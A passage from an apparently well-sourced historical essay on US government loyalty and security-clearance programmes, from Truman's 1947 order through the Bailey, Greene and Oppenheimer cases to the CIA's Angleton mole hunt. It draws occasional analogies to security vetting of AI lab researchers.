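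Politics had a lot to do with the creation of the loyalty programme. President Harry Truman set up a commission on employee loyalty in November 1946, the month his party lost control of Congress. By most accounts, his administration did not think Communist subversion was a major problem but felt it had to respond, according to a reference article from EBSCO. Attorney General Tom Clark and the FBI under J. Edgar Hoover then helped push the commission towards a strict scheme. Truman also hoped that acting first would keep Congress from imposing something harsher, according to vLex's *Loyalty-Security Programs*.

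### Soviet spies in Washington

There were Soviet spies in the US government. In 1943 US Army codebreakers began working on intercepted Soviet telegrams, in a project later known as Venona, and eventually read all or part of about 3,000. The decrypts showed that Americans in several federal agencies and on the atomic bomb project had passed secrets to Moscow during the war. Nathan Gregory Silvermaster, an economist at the Department of Agriculture, ran one group of sources.

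Many of these people were Communists, so an employer looking for Soviet agents in 1947 had good reason to ask about Party membership. But by then Soviet intelligence had broken off contact with many of its American sources, after Elizabeth Bentley, a courier who had carried the Silvermaster group's material, went to the FBI in 1945. The loyalty boards could not use the Venona decrypts because hardly anyone outside the codebreaking unit and the FBI knew about them. The government kept them secret until 1995.

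### From name check to dismissal

Truman signed *Executive Order 9835* (Truman Library) on 21 March 1947. It made each department head personally responsible for removing disloyal civilian staff.

The process started with a name check. Departments sent the FBI the names of all their employees, and the FBI compared them with its files, which held a great deal of political material. For job applicants, investigators also consulted military intelligence, local police, schools, former employers and the files of the House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated suspected Communists. If they found derogatory information about an applicant's loyalty, they had to carry out a full field investigation, which included interviewing people who knew the applicant. For existing staff, the department head decided how extensive the investigation should be.

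An employee under suspicion received written charges, as detailed as the department thought security allowed, and could ask for a hearing before a loyalty board. The department head appointed the board, which had at least three members, all from the employee's own department. The employee could bring a lawyer and witnesses. If the board recommended dismissal, the employee could appeal to the department head and then to the Loyalty Review Board, a central body whose recommendations were not binding. The department head could suspend the employee while the case was pending.

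The employee had no right to question the informants. The FBI could withhold their names even from the department, as long as it explained in writing why secrecy was essential and gave the department enough information about the informants to weigh what they had said.

The Attorney General also drew up a list of organisations he considered totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive, and boards could treat "sympathetic association" with any of them as a sign of disloyalty. In his *Statement by the President on the Government's Employee Loyalty Program*, Truman insisted that membership did not mean automatic dismissal. According to The Week's *Removing 'the enemy within'*, however, the Veterans Administration dismissed James Kutcher, who had lost both legs in the Second World War, for belonging to the Socialist Workers Party, a tiny group hostile to Stalin. Several listed organisations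 sued, and in 1951 the U.S. Supreme Court revived their cases after lower courts had thrown them out.

The programme covered the civilian staff of the executive branch, but not members of Congress or judges. It hardly applied to department heads, because they appointed the loyalty boards, could demand the FBI's reports and heard the first appeal. A case against a department head would have gone to people he had chosen.

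### From disloyalty to unreliability

In 1947, dismissal required a board to find, "on all the evidence", reasonable grounds for believing that the employee was disloyal. *Executive Order 10241* (Truman, 1951) changed the test to "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person". A reasonable doubt, which protects the accused in a criminal trial, was enough to dismiss an employee. Someone whom a board had cleared for lack of reasonable grounds could now lose the job on the same evidence if it left a reasonable doubt.

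Two years later the new president, Dwight Eisenhower, replaced the programme. *Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953) required departments to ensure that employing someone was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". As well as disloyalty, investigators were to look for dishonesty, heavy drinking, drug addiction, serious mental illness, "immoral, or notoriously disgraceful conduct", "sexual perversion" and anything that might expose a person to pressure. The order also required departments to judge again any old cases they had decided under a weaker standard. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance under the new rules in 1954.

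Eisenhower also removed a safeguard by closing the central Loyalty Review Board to new appeals. Department heads could now suspend employees immediately and dismiss them with no outside appeal. Congress had granted these powers to a handful of departments in 1950, and Eisenhower extended them to all departments. The Civil Service Commission was to watch for unfair treatment and report to the National Security Council twice a year, but it could not overturn a dismissal.

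Some of the new criteria made sense, since a clerk who is deep in debt may well be easier to bribe. But "sexual perversion" chiefly meant homosexuality, and departments used the order to remove gay employees on the assumption that Soviet agents could blackmail them (Alpha History's *Executive Order 10450 on government employees (1953)*). This reasoning was partly circular, because the risk of dismissal gave gay employees much of their reason to fear exposure. The government could have removed much of the danger by promising not to dismiss anyone for being gay.

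The State Department had been dismissing gay staff for several years before Eisenhower's order, and the policy continued after the panic about Communists had passed. The Army Map Service dismissed the astronomer Frank Kameny in 1957, and in 1961 the Supreme Court declined to hear his case. The Civil Service Commission did not drop its general ban on gay employees until 1975.

### Dorothy Bailey and the informants

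Dorothy Bailey trained staff at the United States Employment Service. She was 39 and earned $8,000 a year, according to Time. The federal appeals court in Washington set out the record of her case in *Bailey v. Richardson* (1950). She had worked for the government since 1939, lost her job in staff cuts in 1947 and returned the next year on condition that she pass an investigation.

On 31 July 1948 Bailey received a letter from a regional loyalty board saying it had information that she was or had been a Communist, had attended Party meetings and had belonged to two organisations on the Attorney General's list. The letter gave no dates, places or informants' names. Bailey denied everything on oath, except that she had briefly belonged to one of the organisations, the American League for Peace and Democracy. She also said that she had gone to one Communist meeting as a student in 1932, for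 a seminar on the political parties' platforms.

Her Methodist pastor and three officials from her agency testified for her at the hearing, and nobody testified against her. One board member asked whether she had ever written to the Red Cross about segregating donated blood, then pressed her for her personal view. That November the board found reasonable grounds to believe her disloyal. It had her agency dismiss her, and it barred her from civil service examinations for three years.

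Bailey appealed to the Loyalty Review Board with affidavits from some 70 people. She showed that she had backed the Marshall Plan, which the Communist Party opposed, and had favoured American aid to the Allies in 1940, when the Soviet Union had a pact with Hitler. Her union had factional quarrels, so her side asked whether the informants had been active in it. The chairman, Seth Richardson, answered, "I haven't the slightest knowledge as to who they were." The FBI had certified five or six of them as reliable, and he did not think their statements were on oath. One informant had inferred from her associates that she was a Party member.

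Truman's order required the FBI to provide enough information about secret informants for others to judge their reports. In Bailey's case, the FBI only vouched for its informants. She may still have been a Communist. Informants inside the Party would have known, and the FBI had good reason not to expose them. But the board could not tell whether an informant knew, was mistaken, or was acting on a union grudge, and Bailey could not offer an alibi for meetings whose dates were not given.

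The appeals court upheld her dismissal by two votes to one. Judge Prettyman, writing for the majority, admitted that she had not had a trial "in any sense of the word", but held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, did not apply because nobody has a right to a government job. He also thought the president should not have to choose between keeping an employee he reasonably suspected and revealing how he had detected her. He acknowledged that officials could abuse this power, but replied that almost every power can be abused. The majority struck down only the three-year ban, which they considered a punishment without trial.

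Judge Edgerton, dissenting, pointed out that Bailey had no access to secrets. Even a disloyal person could have done little harm in her job, so dismissing her protected nothing. He also collected questions that other boards had asked, such as what books employees read, why they owned records by the Black singer Paul Robeson and whether they entertained Black guests at home. He argued that such questions pushed civil servants into voicing only orthodox opinions.

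On 30 April 1951, the U.S. Supreme Court split evenly in *Bailey v. Richardson*, which left the lower court's ruling in place but set no precedent. Tom Clark, by then a justice, took no part.

### How many people, and how many spies

Clark published an early count while he was still Attorney General. Time's *Some Were Disloyal* gives his figures, which include 44 people whom investigators had confused with suspects of the same name. An article on the website Portside has totals for Truman's whole programme. The Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program* quotes estimates up to 1956 from a book edited by the historian Richard Kirkendall. Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program* gives a Civil Service Commission count for the Eisenhower years.

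| Source | Coverage | People checked | Dismissed | Resigned or withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, in Time | First part of Truman's programme | About 2.1 million | 59 recommended for dismissal | 883 |
| Portside | All of Truman's programme | 4.76 million checks | 560 | 6,828 |
| Kirkendall, quoted by the Truman Library | 1947 to 1956 | Over 5 million | About 2,700 | About 12,000 |
| Civil Service Commission, in Today in Civil Liberties History | Eisenhower's programme | Not given | 8,008 together with resignations | Included in the 8,008 |

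Much of the difference between 560 and 2,700 dismissals is probably due to the periods covered, since Kirkendall's higher estimate includes three years under Eisenhower's wider criteria. Of the 8,008 "security risks" who left in the Eisenhower years, 5,912 left for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

Politicians blurred that distinction. When the Eisenhower administration announced 1,456 departures, and later 2,200, Republican speakers used the figures as evidence of subversion under Truman without explaining that the totals also covered "drunks, debtors, perverts and blabbermouths", as Time put it. If a security programme's results can win votes, its managers have a reason to find more risks, whether or not there are more spies.

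The resignations are harder to interpret because the figures don't show people's reasons. Under Truman, about twelve people resigned or withdrew an application for each one dismissed. Some may have been Soviet sympathisers who left before anyone exposed them. Others surely had nothing to hide but could not face the expense or publicity of a hearing, and some would have changed jobs anyway.

The programme did not discover a single spy, according to Portside, which also reports its defenders' argument that it deterred potential subversives. It may have, but nobody can count the people who decided not to apply. In March 1949 the FBI arrested Judith Coplon, a suspected Soviet agent in the Justice Department, after a Venona decrypt led it to her. The loyalty boards played no part. Counterintelligence that began with evidence of stolen secrets was far more effective than asking millions of people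 about their sympathies.

The programme was much better at finding dissenters than spies. Officials invasively investigated dozens of Black employees for civil rights activity outside work, and did the same to supporters of organised labour. According to The Week, Bertha Lomax lost her job at the Government Printing Office just for belonging to the NAACP, the country's main civil rights organisation. Truman ordered an end to segregation in the armed forces in 1948, so it is very unlikely that he designed the programme to silence opponents of segregation. It could do so anyway because the boards had no definition of "disloyal", and some members applied the word to whatever opinions they found strange.

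### Peters and Cole

The Supreme Court set the first limits on the programme years after it began. John Peters, a professor of medicine at Yale, spent four to ten days a year in Washington advising on research grants and saw no classified material. *Peters v. Hobby* (1955) describes how his department's board cleared him in 1949 and, after Truman lowered the standard for dismissal, cleared him again in 1952. In 1953 the Loyalty Review Board took up the case on its own initiative. A former president of Yale and a federal judge spoke for him, and nobody testified against him, but the board found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty and barred him from federal service for three years.

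The Supreme Court ruled in June 1955 that the board had no power to reopen cases that employees had won. Truman had created it to hear employees' appeals, and the board had given itself the wider power in its own regulations. The court ordered the Civil Service Commission to delete the finding against Peters from its records, but he did not get his post back because his appointment would have expired at the end of 1953 anyway. The board was separate from his department and should have protected employees, but once it could choose its own cases, it became a second body that could accuse them.

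The government dismissed Cole, a food and drug inspector in New York, over his alleged Communist associates, using the summary powers that Eisenhower had extended to every department. In *Cole v. Young* (1956) the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had meant those powers only for sensitive positions, in which an employee could directly endanger the nation's safety. The court reasoned that if "national security" covered everything that makes a country strong, department heads could bypass the ordinary employment laws whenever they liked, since an incompetent worker is a surer threat to the general welfare than one whose loyalty is merely in doubt. Departments could still dismiss other employees as disloyal, but only through the normal procedures.

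This limit was substantial because it tied the harshest powers to the damage a person could do in a particular job, which someone can check without asking about their opinions. But it would not have protected Bailey, because the government removed her under Truman's order, which covered every job, and not under the summary powers.

### William Greene loses his clearance

William Greene's position was closer to that of an AI researcher, because he worked for a private company that wanted to keep him. He had joined the Engineering and Research Corporation (ERCO) as a junior engineer in 1937 and risen to vice-president and general manager. He helped to develop a flight simulator and a rocket launcher that the Navy had long used. ERCO got most of its business from military contracts, and it had agreed to exclude from its classified work anyone the armed services named.

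According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), a military board withdrew Greene's clearance in December 1951. He asked for a hearing, and an appeals board restored his access to secret work within a week of hearing him. The Secretary of Defense then abolished both boards. On 17 April 1953, before their replacements were working, the Secretary of the Navy, Robert Anderson, reviewed the file himself and, without a hearing, told ERCO to exclude Greene from its plants. ERCO asked to discuss the matter, and the Navy replied that this would serve no useful purpose. The contract did not oblige ERCO to dismiss Greene, but the company had no work for a general manager who could not enter its plants.

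Greene got his second hearing a year later. The charges concerned 1942 to 1947, when he was married to a woman whom investigators described as an ardent Communist. He had belonged to a suspect bookshop association, kept *Das Kapital* in the house, invested about $1,000 in a radio station with supposedly pro-Communist news, and attended a dinner held by an alleged Communist front, as had several Supreme Court justices. He had also visited the Soviet embassy. ERCO's senior executives, whose own clearances nobody challenged, said he went there to sell the company's products. Board members asked his witnesses whether the beds in his former home had mattresses and whether his ex-wife wore a dress to receive guests.

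One charge had more substance. Greene had known Nathan Gregory Silvermaster and William Ullman, whom the charges identified as members of a Soviet spy ring, and the Venona decrypts support that identification. Silvermaster had been the boss of Greene's ex-wife. An investigator who saw a senior defence engineer in regular contact with two Soviet agents should have looked further. The hearing should then have established what passed between them, but it couldn't, because it relied on reports of what unnamed people had told investigators. The board had met neither the informants nor, apparently, the investigators.

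It upheld the Navy's decision. Greene had earned $18,000 a year at ERCO, and the best job he could then find was in an architect's office and paid $4,400.

On 29 June 1959 the Supreme Court ruled for him by eight votes to one. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote at length about why accused people need to confront witnesses, who may have bad memories, grudges or prejudices. But the Court ruled only that the Defense Department could not take people's jobs away through hearings without cross-examination, because neither the president nor Congress had explicitly authorised it to do so. Warren expressly left open whether such hearings would be constitutional if either authorised them.

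Tom Clark was the lone dissenter. He wrote that nobody except the president has a constitutional right to the government's secrets, and that losing a job for lack of access to them does not create such a right. He also complained that the defence establishment needed to know at once whether its programme was constitutional, a fair point, since the programme covered about three million people. After Bailey, Peters, Cole and Greene, it was still unclear whether the Constitution gave a person accused of disloyalty any right to face the accuser. In the last three cases the accused won because officials had exceeded the powers that a president or Congress had given them, so a president could get round such a ruling by writing a clearer order.

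A lower court had every ruling against Greene removed from government records, but he still had to fight for his lost pay. The Defense Department refused his claim under the rules in force when he made it, and offered to consider it under a new regulation that would have required him to show he qualified for a clearance at that time. He went back to the Supreme Court, which ruled in his favour in February 1964 (U.S. Supreme Court's *Greene v. United States* (1964)). On 19 June, more than eleven years after ERCO dismissed him, he won $46,530.99 (U.S. Court of Claims' *Greene* (1964)). The award covered less than three and a half years of the difference between the two salaries in the record.

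### The hearings of 1960

Eisenhower responded to the 1959 ruling with Executive Order 10865 of 20 February 1960, which the American Presidency Project reproduces. It applied to people in private industry who needed access to classified information. Before the government could finally refuse or withdraw that access, it now normally had to give them:

- written reasons, as detailed as national security permitted
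- time to reply and prepare, and a chance to appear in person with a lawyer
- an opportunity to cross-examine people who had made damaging statements about them on disputed points
- a written decision on each allegation.

Under the same order, a decision against someone was "in no sense" a finding about their loyalty. This mattered to people like Greene, who had to look for other work while under government suspicion.

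The right to cross-examine had large gaps. A department could use a statement from a secret intelligence informant if the head of the department supplying it certified that naming the informant would seriously harm the national interest. It could also use one from a witness who was dead, ill or absent for another reason the department head thought sufficient. The accused then received a summary, and only the department head, after personally reviewing the case, could decide against them. Most of the departments could not compel witnesses to attend.

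The department head could also bypass the hearing by determining that it was incompatible with national security. The head had to make that determination personally, and nobody could overrule it. Today in Civil Liberties History's *Groups Criticize President Eisenhower’s New Security Order for Defense Workers* reports that the Workers Defense League, a labour rights group, objected that agency heads would be both prosecutor and judge. For the armed forces, the head was the Secretary of Defense, so a Navy secretary like Anderson could no longer have used this power against Greene, but the Secretary of Defense could have. The Supreme Court later made outside review harder still in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

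The order restrained only the government, so a contractor did not have to hold a hearing before dismissing an engineer for its own reasons.

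## The hearing that removed J. Robert Oppenheimer, 1954

On paper, J. Robert Oppenheimer had a much better chance to defend himself than Dorothy Bailey or William Greene. At his four-week hearing in April and May 1954, he knew the charges, had four lawyers, and could question every witness against him. But Lewis Strauss, who wanted him out, had picked the hearing board, was getting reports on Oppenheimer's talks with his lawyers, and had a vote in the final decision.

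Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC was the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. His case is the closest to the worry about AI labs, because he had argued against rushing to build a powerful technology and a security process then removed him from the debate.

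### The hydrogen bomb and Lewis Strauss

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. That October Oppenheimer's committee considered whether the United States should respond with a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb, which might be thousands of times as powerful. The eight members present advised against it on technical, strategic, political and moral grounds. Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied against their advice. On 31 January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

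Oppenheimer kept giving unwelcome advice. He contributed to a report that favoured small battlefield weapons over relying only on huge bombs, and had a minor part in a study that recommended stronger air defences. Both annoyed the Air Force, which drew money and prestige from its long-range bombers. He also wanted the government to tell the public roughly how many atomic weapons it had.

Strauss also had a personal grievance against Oppenheimer, who at a 1949 congressional hearing had ridiculed his fears about exporting radioactive isotopes. When President Eisenhower made him chairman of the AEC in June 1953, Strauss told the president that he could not do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with the programme, according to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history of the case.

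### William Borden's letter

On 7 November 1953, William Borden wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent (Borden, 1953, *William Borden Letter to J. Edgar Hoover Regarding Oppenheimer*). Borden had until recently run the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

Some of Borden's evidence deserved attention. Oppenheimer had given money to the Communist Party until 1942, and his wife and brother had been members. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for Moscow at Los Alamos, had said that the Soviets had a source in Berkeley, where Oppenheimer taught. But Borden also listed Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb, uranium supplies and nuclear submarines, and concluded that Oppenheimer had probably given it under Soviet direction. A loyal adviser who thought the hydrogen bomb was a mistake would have given much the same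 advice.

The FBI found that Borden had distorted many of his points, though it still considered Oppenheimer a serious security threat. An AEC security official called the letter "a rehash of old stuff". Eisenhower's staff worried more about Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was then accusing the government of sheltering Communists and would probably hear of the letter. On 3 December Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all classified information.

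On 21 December Strauss and the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, showed Oppenheimer a list of charges and discussed whether he might resign. They gave him less than a day to decide and did not let him take the list away. He refused to resign because that would have meant agreeing that he was unfit to serve.

Oppenheimer's clearance was due to lapse at the end of June 1954. His lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, proposed that the AEC restore the clearance, stop consulting him and let it expire. Strauss and Nichols refused. Accepting would have been politically risky while McCarthy was active, but it would have kept new secrets from Oppenheimer about as well as a hearing could. They seem to have wanted either a resignation or a finding against him.

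### An inquiry with a prosecutor

The AEC called the hearing an inquiry, not a trial. The university president Gordon Gray chaired the board, and the other members were the industrialist Thomas Morgan and the chemist Ward Evans. Strauss chose them largely because he expected them to rule against Oppenheimer. He also hired Roger Robb, a combative trial lawyer, to present the AEC's case. The official record calls Robb's questioning of Oppenheimer "cross-examination", as Tribune's *The Inquisition of Oppenheimer* (1955) pointed out.

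Robb, who acted as prosecutor, spent the week before the hearing going through Oppenheimer's files with the board, while the defence was shut out. A criminal court would have kept the prosecutor away from the judges before the trial. The board eventually read about 3,000 pages of file material, as much as the hearing transcript. Oppenheimer's lawyers never saw the FBI reports in the files, so they could not correct any mistakes in them.

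Garrison had asked in February for documents including the minutes of the 1947 meeting at which the AEC cleared Oppenheimer. Nichols refused them all. During the hearing, Robb had documents declassified on the spot and confronted witnesses with them. Someone who misremembers an eleven-year-old conversation can easily look like a liar in such an exchange. If the AEC could declassify a paper as soon as Robb needed it, national security had not been a good reason to withhold it from Garrison.

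Nichols had a partial answer. The AEC had offered in January to process a clearance for Garrison, who declined and then changed his mind in late March, when little time was left for a background check. But Robb's clearance took only eight days. Strauss told Nichols not to give Garrison an emergency clearance, according to diary entries that the historian Gregg Herken cites in the notes for chapter seventeen of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*.

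The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephones and listened in on his lawyers. The historian Priscilla McMillan counted at least 273 reports that the bureau's liaison officer carried to Strauss or Robb in the first half of 1954, which let the two men prepare for the defence's moves. Shortly before the hearing, an FBI official reminded a colleague that the taps had produced "absolutely no information of security interest". The colleague replied that Strauss wanted them to continue until after the hearing. By then, the surveillance was supposedly protecting atomic secrets but was only helping one side win the case.

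Robb was also selective with witnesses. He dropped a senior Air Force officer who conceded there was no evidence Oppenheimer had tried to sabotage the system for detecting distant nuclear tests. The night before Teller testified, Robb told him things he knew would upset him, according to Oppenheimer's biographer Martin Sherwin in The New York Sun's *Move To Restore Reputation Of ‘Father of A-Bomb’*.

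### The Chevalier lie

Oppenheimer had nevertheless lied to security officers about an attempt at espionage. In the winter of 1942–43 Haakon Chevalier, a close friend who taught French at Berkeley, told him that a chemical engineer named George Eltenton could pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused. But he waited about eight months before reporting the approach to Colonel Boris Pash of military intelligence, and then said that an intermediary, whom he would not name, had approached three people. He named Chevalier in December 1943, when General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, ordered him to. In 1946 he told the FBI that Chevalier had approached only him and that he had made up the rest to protect his friend.

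Robb asked Oppenheimer whether he had told Pash "a whole fabrication and tissue of lies", and Oppenheimer answered, "Right." The exchange is in the full transcript, available in the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*. The AEC's majority later quoted Robb's words as Oppenheimer's own sworn description.

Nichols thought the detailed story of 1943 was probably true and the later one false, since an innocent man was unlikely to invent a lie that made him and his friend look guilty. Garrison guessed afterwards that Oppenheimer had only meant to keep Chevalier out of it, but was a bad liar and got confused. Either way, Oppenheimer admitted he had impeded an espionage investigation. He also stayed friends with Chevalier, who visited him in Princeton in 1950 and hosted him for dinner in Paris in December 1953. Eisenhower said this made no sense to him.

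Some historians think the rules at the time justified the result, even though the hearing was unfair. Under Executive Order 10450, Oppenheimer's access had to be "clearly consistent" with national security, so any serious doubt counted against him. A junior engineer who had told Pash the same lies would probably have lost his clearance in 1943. Groves kept Oppenheimer because he considered him essential to the bomb. The majority therefore had some reason to complain that Oppenheimer had "consistently placed himself outside the rules which govern others".

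### The two votes

In late May, Gray's board unanimously found Oppenheimer loyal and discreet with secrets, but Gray and Morgan voted against restoring his clearance. A news report from the time in Papers Past lists their reasons: "serious disregard" for security requirements, "susceptibility to influence", "disturbing conduct" in the hydrogen bomb programme and a lack of candour in his testimony.

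The third reason was his advice on the hydrogen bomb. The board accepted that he had not openly opposed the project after Truman's decision, but thought it would have gone faster with his enthusiastic support. Time's *A Matter of Character* quotes the board's complaint that he had perhaps gone beyond the role of a scientific adviser "to exercise highly persuasive influence" on matters that were not purely technical. Evans dissented, saying that Oppenheimer "did not hinder the development of the H-bomb".

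Nichols then sent the commissioners a recommendation that avoided the question of enthusiasm and relied on Oppenheimer's truthfulness and his Communist associations. The defence didn't see it until after the decision, and the AEC refused to let Garrison argue his case in person. In mid-June the AEC published the transcript, although Gray had assured witnesses more than thirty times that it was confidential. Harold Green, the AEC lawyer who drafted the charges, later wrote that a hidden microphone had picked up Oppenheimer's lawyers saying that publication would devastate his image. According to Green, Strauss hoped publication would win over wavering commissioners.

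They were also under pressure from Congress. A Federation of American Scientists newsletter reported that the Joint Committee's chairman had said he might hold hearings if the AEC cleared Oppenheimer, but not if it upheld the board.

On 29 June 1954, one day before Oppenheimer's clearance would have lapsed, the commissioners voted four to one against him. The majority opinion of the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) found "fundamental defects" in his character and cited six examples, the first being the Chevalier affair. The physicist Henry Smyth cast the only vote for him. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Smyth (1954) called the Chevalier lie inexcusable, but noted that it was eleven years old and that Oppenheimer had done nothing like it since. He thought the evidence for the other five examples was thin.

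| Subject | The majority's complaint | Smyth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rossi Lomanitz, a former student | Oppenheimer testified that he would not have supported Lomanitz's return to the project had he known that he was an active Communist or had leaked information. In 1943 he had told officers that he knew both. | An error of memory. He had sent his letter of support to an officer who already knew the facts. |
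| Rudy Lambert, a Communist official | He suggested in 1943 that he did not know Lambert, but had met him at least six times. | The charge depends on a garbled transcript. |
| Bernard Peters, a physicist | He contradicted his testimony to Congress about Peters in a letter to a newspaper. | The letter argued that political views should not cost a scientist a teaching job. |
| Glenn Seaborg, an absent committee member | He called the committee "surprisingly unanimous" on the hydrogen bomb, though Seaborg had written to him with doubts about opposing it. | He had nothing to gain by hiding the letter and then leaving it in his files for the AEC. |
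| Joseph Weinberg, a physicist | He told the FBI in 1950 that he had not known Weinberg was a Communist, but had said so in 1943. | The charge depends on a garbled transcript. |

Smyth and the majority also disagreed on the more basic question of what a security risk was. Smyth defined it as someone who might reveal secrets, and years of surveillance had produced no sign that Oppenheimer ever had. The majority took the term to cover a person's general character and obedience to security officers. Their definition is much easier to use against a critic, because almost anyone with a long career has misremembered something, evaded a question or kept up an unwise friendship.

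### Conduct or policy advice?

The majority denied that Oppenheimer's opinions on the hydrogen bomb had mattered to the commissioners or to Gray's board. The board's own report contradicts the claim about the board. The claim about the commissioners is harder to judge, because four of them could have disliked his advice and also sincerely believed that he was untruthful.

The timing suggests that security concerns alone did not prompt the case. The army had known about the Chevalier lie since 1943 and the FBI since 1946, and the AEC had unanimously cleared Oppenheimer in 1947. Nichols later argued that the AEC had not known much about his past then, because Groves had given his secret files to the FBI. The security rules had also become stricter in 1953. But neither point explains why Borden and Strauss pursued this particular scientist. Borden had commissioned a history of the hydrogen bomb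 programme to find out who had delayed it, and Strauss had disagreed with Oppenheimer for years about many of the most important issues before the AEC. The Spectator (1954) presumed that Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb was the main reason for reopening his case.

Oppenheimer's advice against the hydrogen bomb very probably started the case, and his lies gave the commissioners a respectable reason to rule against him. If he had campaigned for the bomb with the same past, McCarthy might still have come after him, but Strauss almost certainly would not have. Groves's behaviour supports this, since he learned of the lie while he needed Oppenheimer and kept him on.

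The AEC was also more forgiving of its own lapses than of Oppenheimer's. Eugene Zuckert, one of the commissioners, lost part of the secret transcript on a train on 11 June, less than three weeks before he voted on Oppenheimer's trustworthiness. Someone found the missing part within days.

### Other scientists, and the 2022 order

Aftergood (2006) writes in *FAS Statement on Personnel Security (1954)* that the withdrawal of Oppenheimer's clearance sent "shock waves" through the scientific community. If the man who had done more than anyone to build the atomic bomb was a security risk, any scientist might be. Garrison asked the AEC how a scientist could risk advising the government if a security board might later weigh "the degree of his enthusiasm for some official program". Green resigned from the AEC because he thought the case had become political.

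These reactions show that people were alarmed, but it is much harder to show that scientists changed their advice, because the opinions they kept to themselves left no record. Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi, at least, who had both testified for Oppenheimer, continued to advise the government and supported a ban on nuclear tests, which Strauss opposed. The case also hurt Oppenheimer's opponents. Many physicists shunned Teller, and in 1959 the Senate refused to confirm Strauss as commerce secretary, partly because of what he had done to Oppenheimer.

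None of this overturned the decision. Oppenheimer had waived an appeal to the AEC's review board to get a quick ruling, and after the commissioners voted there was no higher body inside the AEC to appeal to. In 2004 a Senate committee praised his loyal service without mentioning the hearing. His biographers, former directors of Los Alamos and several lawyers then campaigned for a reversal.

On 16 December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision. She found that the AEC had broken its own rules and that these failures were "material to the fairness of the proceeding". She declined to say whether Oppenheimer should have kept his clearance, because that judgment depends on the credibility of testimony that nobody could weigh properly so much later. That was probably her real reason, since Oppenheimer had died in 1967 and most of the witnesses were also long dead. The American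 Spectator's *The Undeserved Rehabilitation of J. Robert Oppenheimer* instead took her silence as an admission that he had been a security risk.

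## The CIA's search for traitors, from Angleton to Ames

James Angleton ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974 and spent roughly the last ten of those years hunting for Soviet spies among its officers. Unlike Lewis Strauss, who had used a security process against a man whose advice he disliked, Angleton seems to have sincerely believed the spies existed. He ended many careers and found, at most, one minor agent. A decade after Angleton left, a CIA officer named Aldrich Ames began selling the agency's secrets to Moscow. The CIA and the FBI took almost nine years to arrest him, and in that time he passed two polygraph tests.

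### Anatoli Golitsyn and the letter K

Angleton had good reason to be suspicious. During the Second World War he had worked in a secret unit that knew how the Allies were feeding Germany false information, so he had seen large-scale deception succeed. Around 1960, Western services discovered spies in their ranks and lost agents in the East. In 1963 Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and friend of Angleton's, defected to Moscow. In *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors*, the CIA historian Robarge (2009) thinks Angleton was justified in presuming that the Soviets had penetrated the CIA as well.

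Angleton had only one source on who the spy might be, Anatoli Golitsyn, a KGB officer who had defected to the United States. Golitsyn said that a mole known as Sasha had worked for the CIA, and the hunt concentrated on people whose names began with K. No other source, human or technical, could confirm his allegations, which became more fantastic over time.

The chief suspect was Peter Karlow, a decorated war veteran. Angleton forced him to resign in 1963, according to a 1992 Deseret News article about journalist David Wise's book *Molehunt*. Wise counted more than 120 people whose careers the search damaged or destroyed, and concluded that there had probably been no mole. Investigators came to suspect Igor Orlov, a low-level agent in Germany, but the FBI never proved that he was a spy. Robarge treats Sasha as real and thinks Wise exaggerated in saying the hunt "shattered" the agency, but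 agrees that it hurt the CIA much more than Sasha did.

Suspects had no hearing like Oppenheimer's, and some did not learn for years why their promotions had stopped. The CIA eventually compensated victims under a law nicknamed the Mole Relief Act. Karlow secretly received nearly $500,000 and a medal in 1989, 26 years after he lost his job.

The hunt also made the CIA turn away people who wanted to help it. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet defence researcher who became the agency's most important spy in the 1980s, had to offer his services repeatedly because officers still feared a Soviet trick. By Wise's account, they refused him three times.

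Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, suffered most. He arrived soon after President Kennedy's murder and said that the KGB had had nothing to do with it. Angleton and others thought Moscow had sent him to say so and to discredit Golitsyn. The CIA locked Nosenko up without trial for more than three years, much of it in solitary confinement, and interrogated him as an enemy. An official history, *Counterintelligence in the Turbulent 1960s and 1970s*, calls this an "illegal imprisonment". The CIA later accepted him as genuine and paid him compensation, although the officer who had handled him was still arguing in 2007 that he was a fake. Angleton's theory was much of the reason for the detention. Popular accounts often say that he also ordered it, which Robarge considers unproven.

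### Why nobody tested the theory

The CIA's Soviet division normally handled defectors from the KGB, and Angleton's staff only checked whether they were genuine. According to an article published by CF2R, a French centre for intelligence research, Angleton's staff took over handling Golitsyn as well. The staff who were supposed to question his claims then depended on him for their most important case.

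Few others could see enough of the evidence to form their own view. Angleton kept extensive files outside the agency's normal records and hinted at secrets too sensitive to share, which Robarge thinks was partly a tactic to advance his interests. Colleagues who disagreed with Angleton could never be sure he didn't have a decisive document in his safe. He could also be threatening towards them.

Angleton's reputation protected him as well. He was brilliant and knew more than almost anyone about the history of Soviet operations. He also controlled the CIA's relations with Israel, which gave him influence well beyond his own staff. William Colby, who later dismissed him, called him "an institution". Richard Helms, the agency's director from 1966 to 1973, defended him for years.

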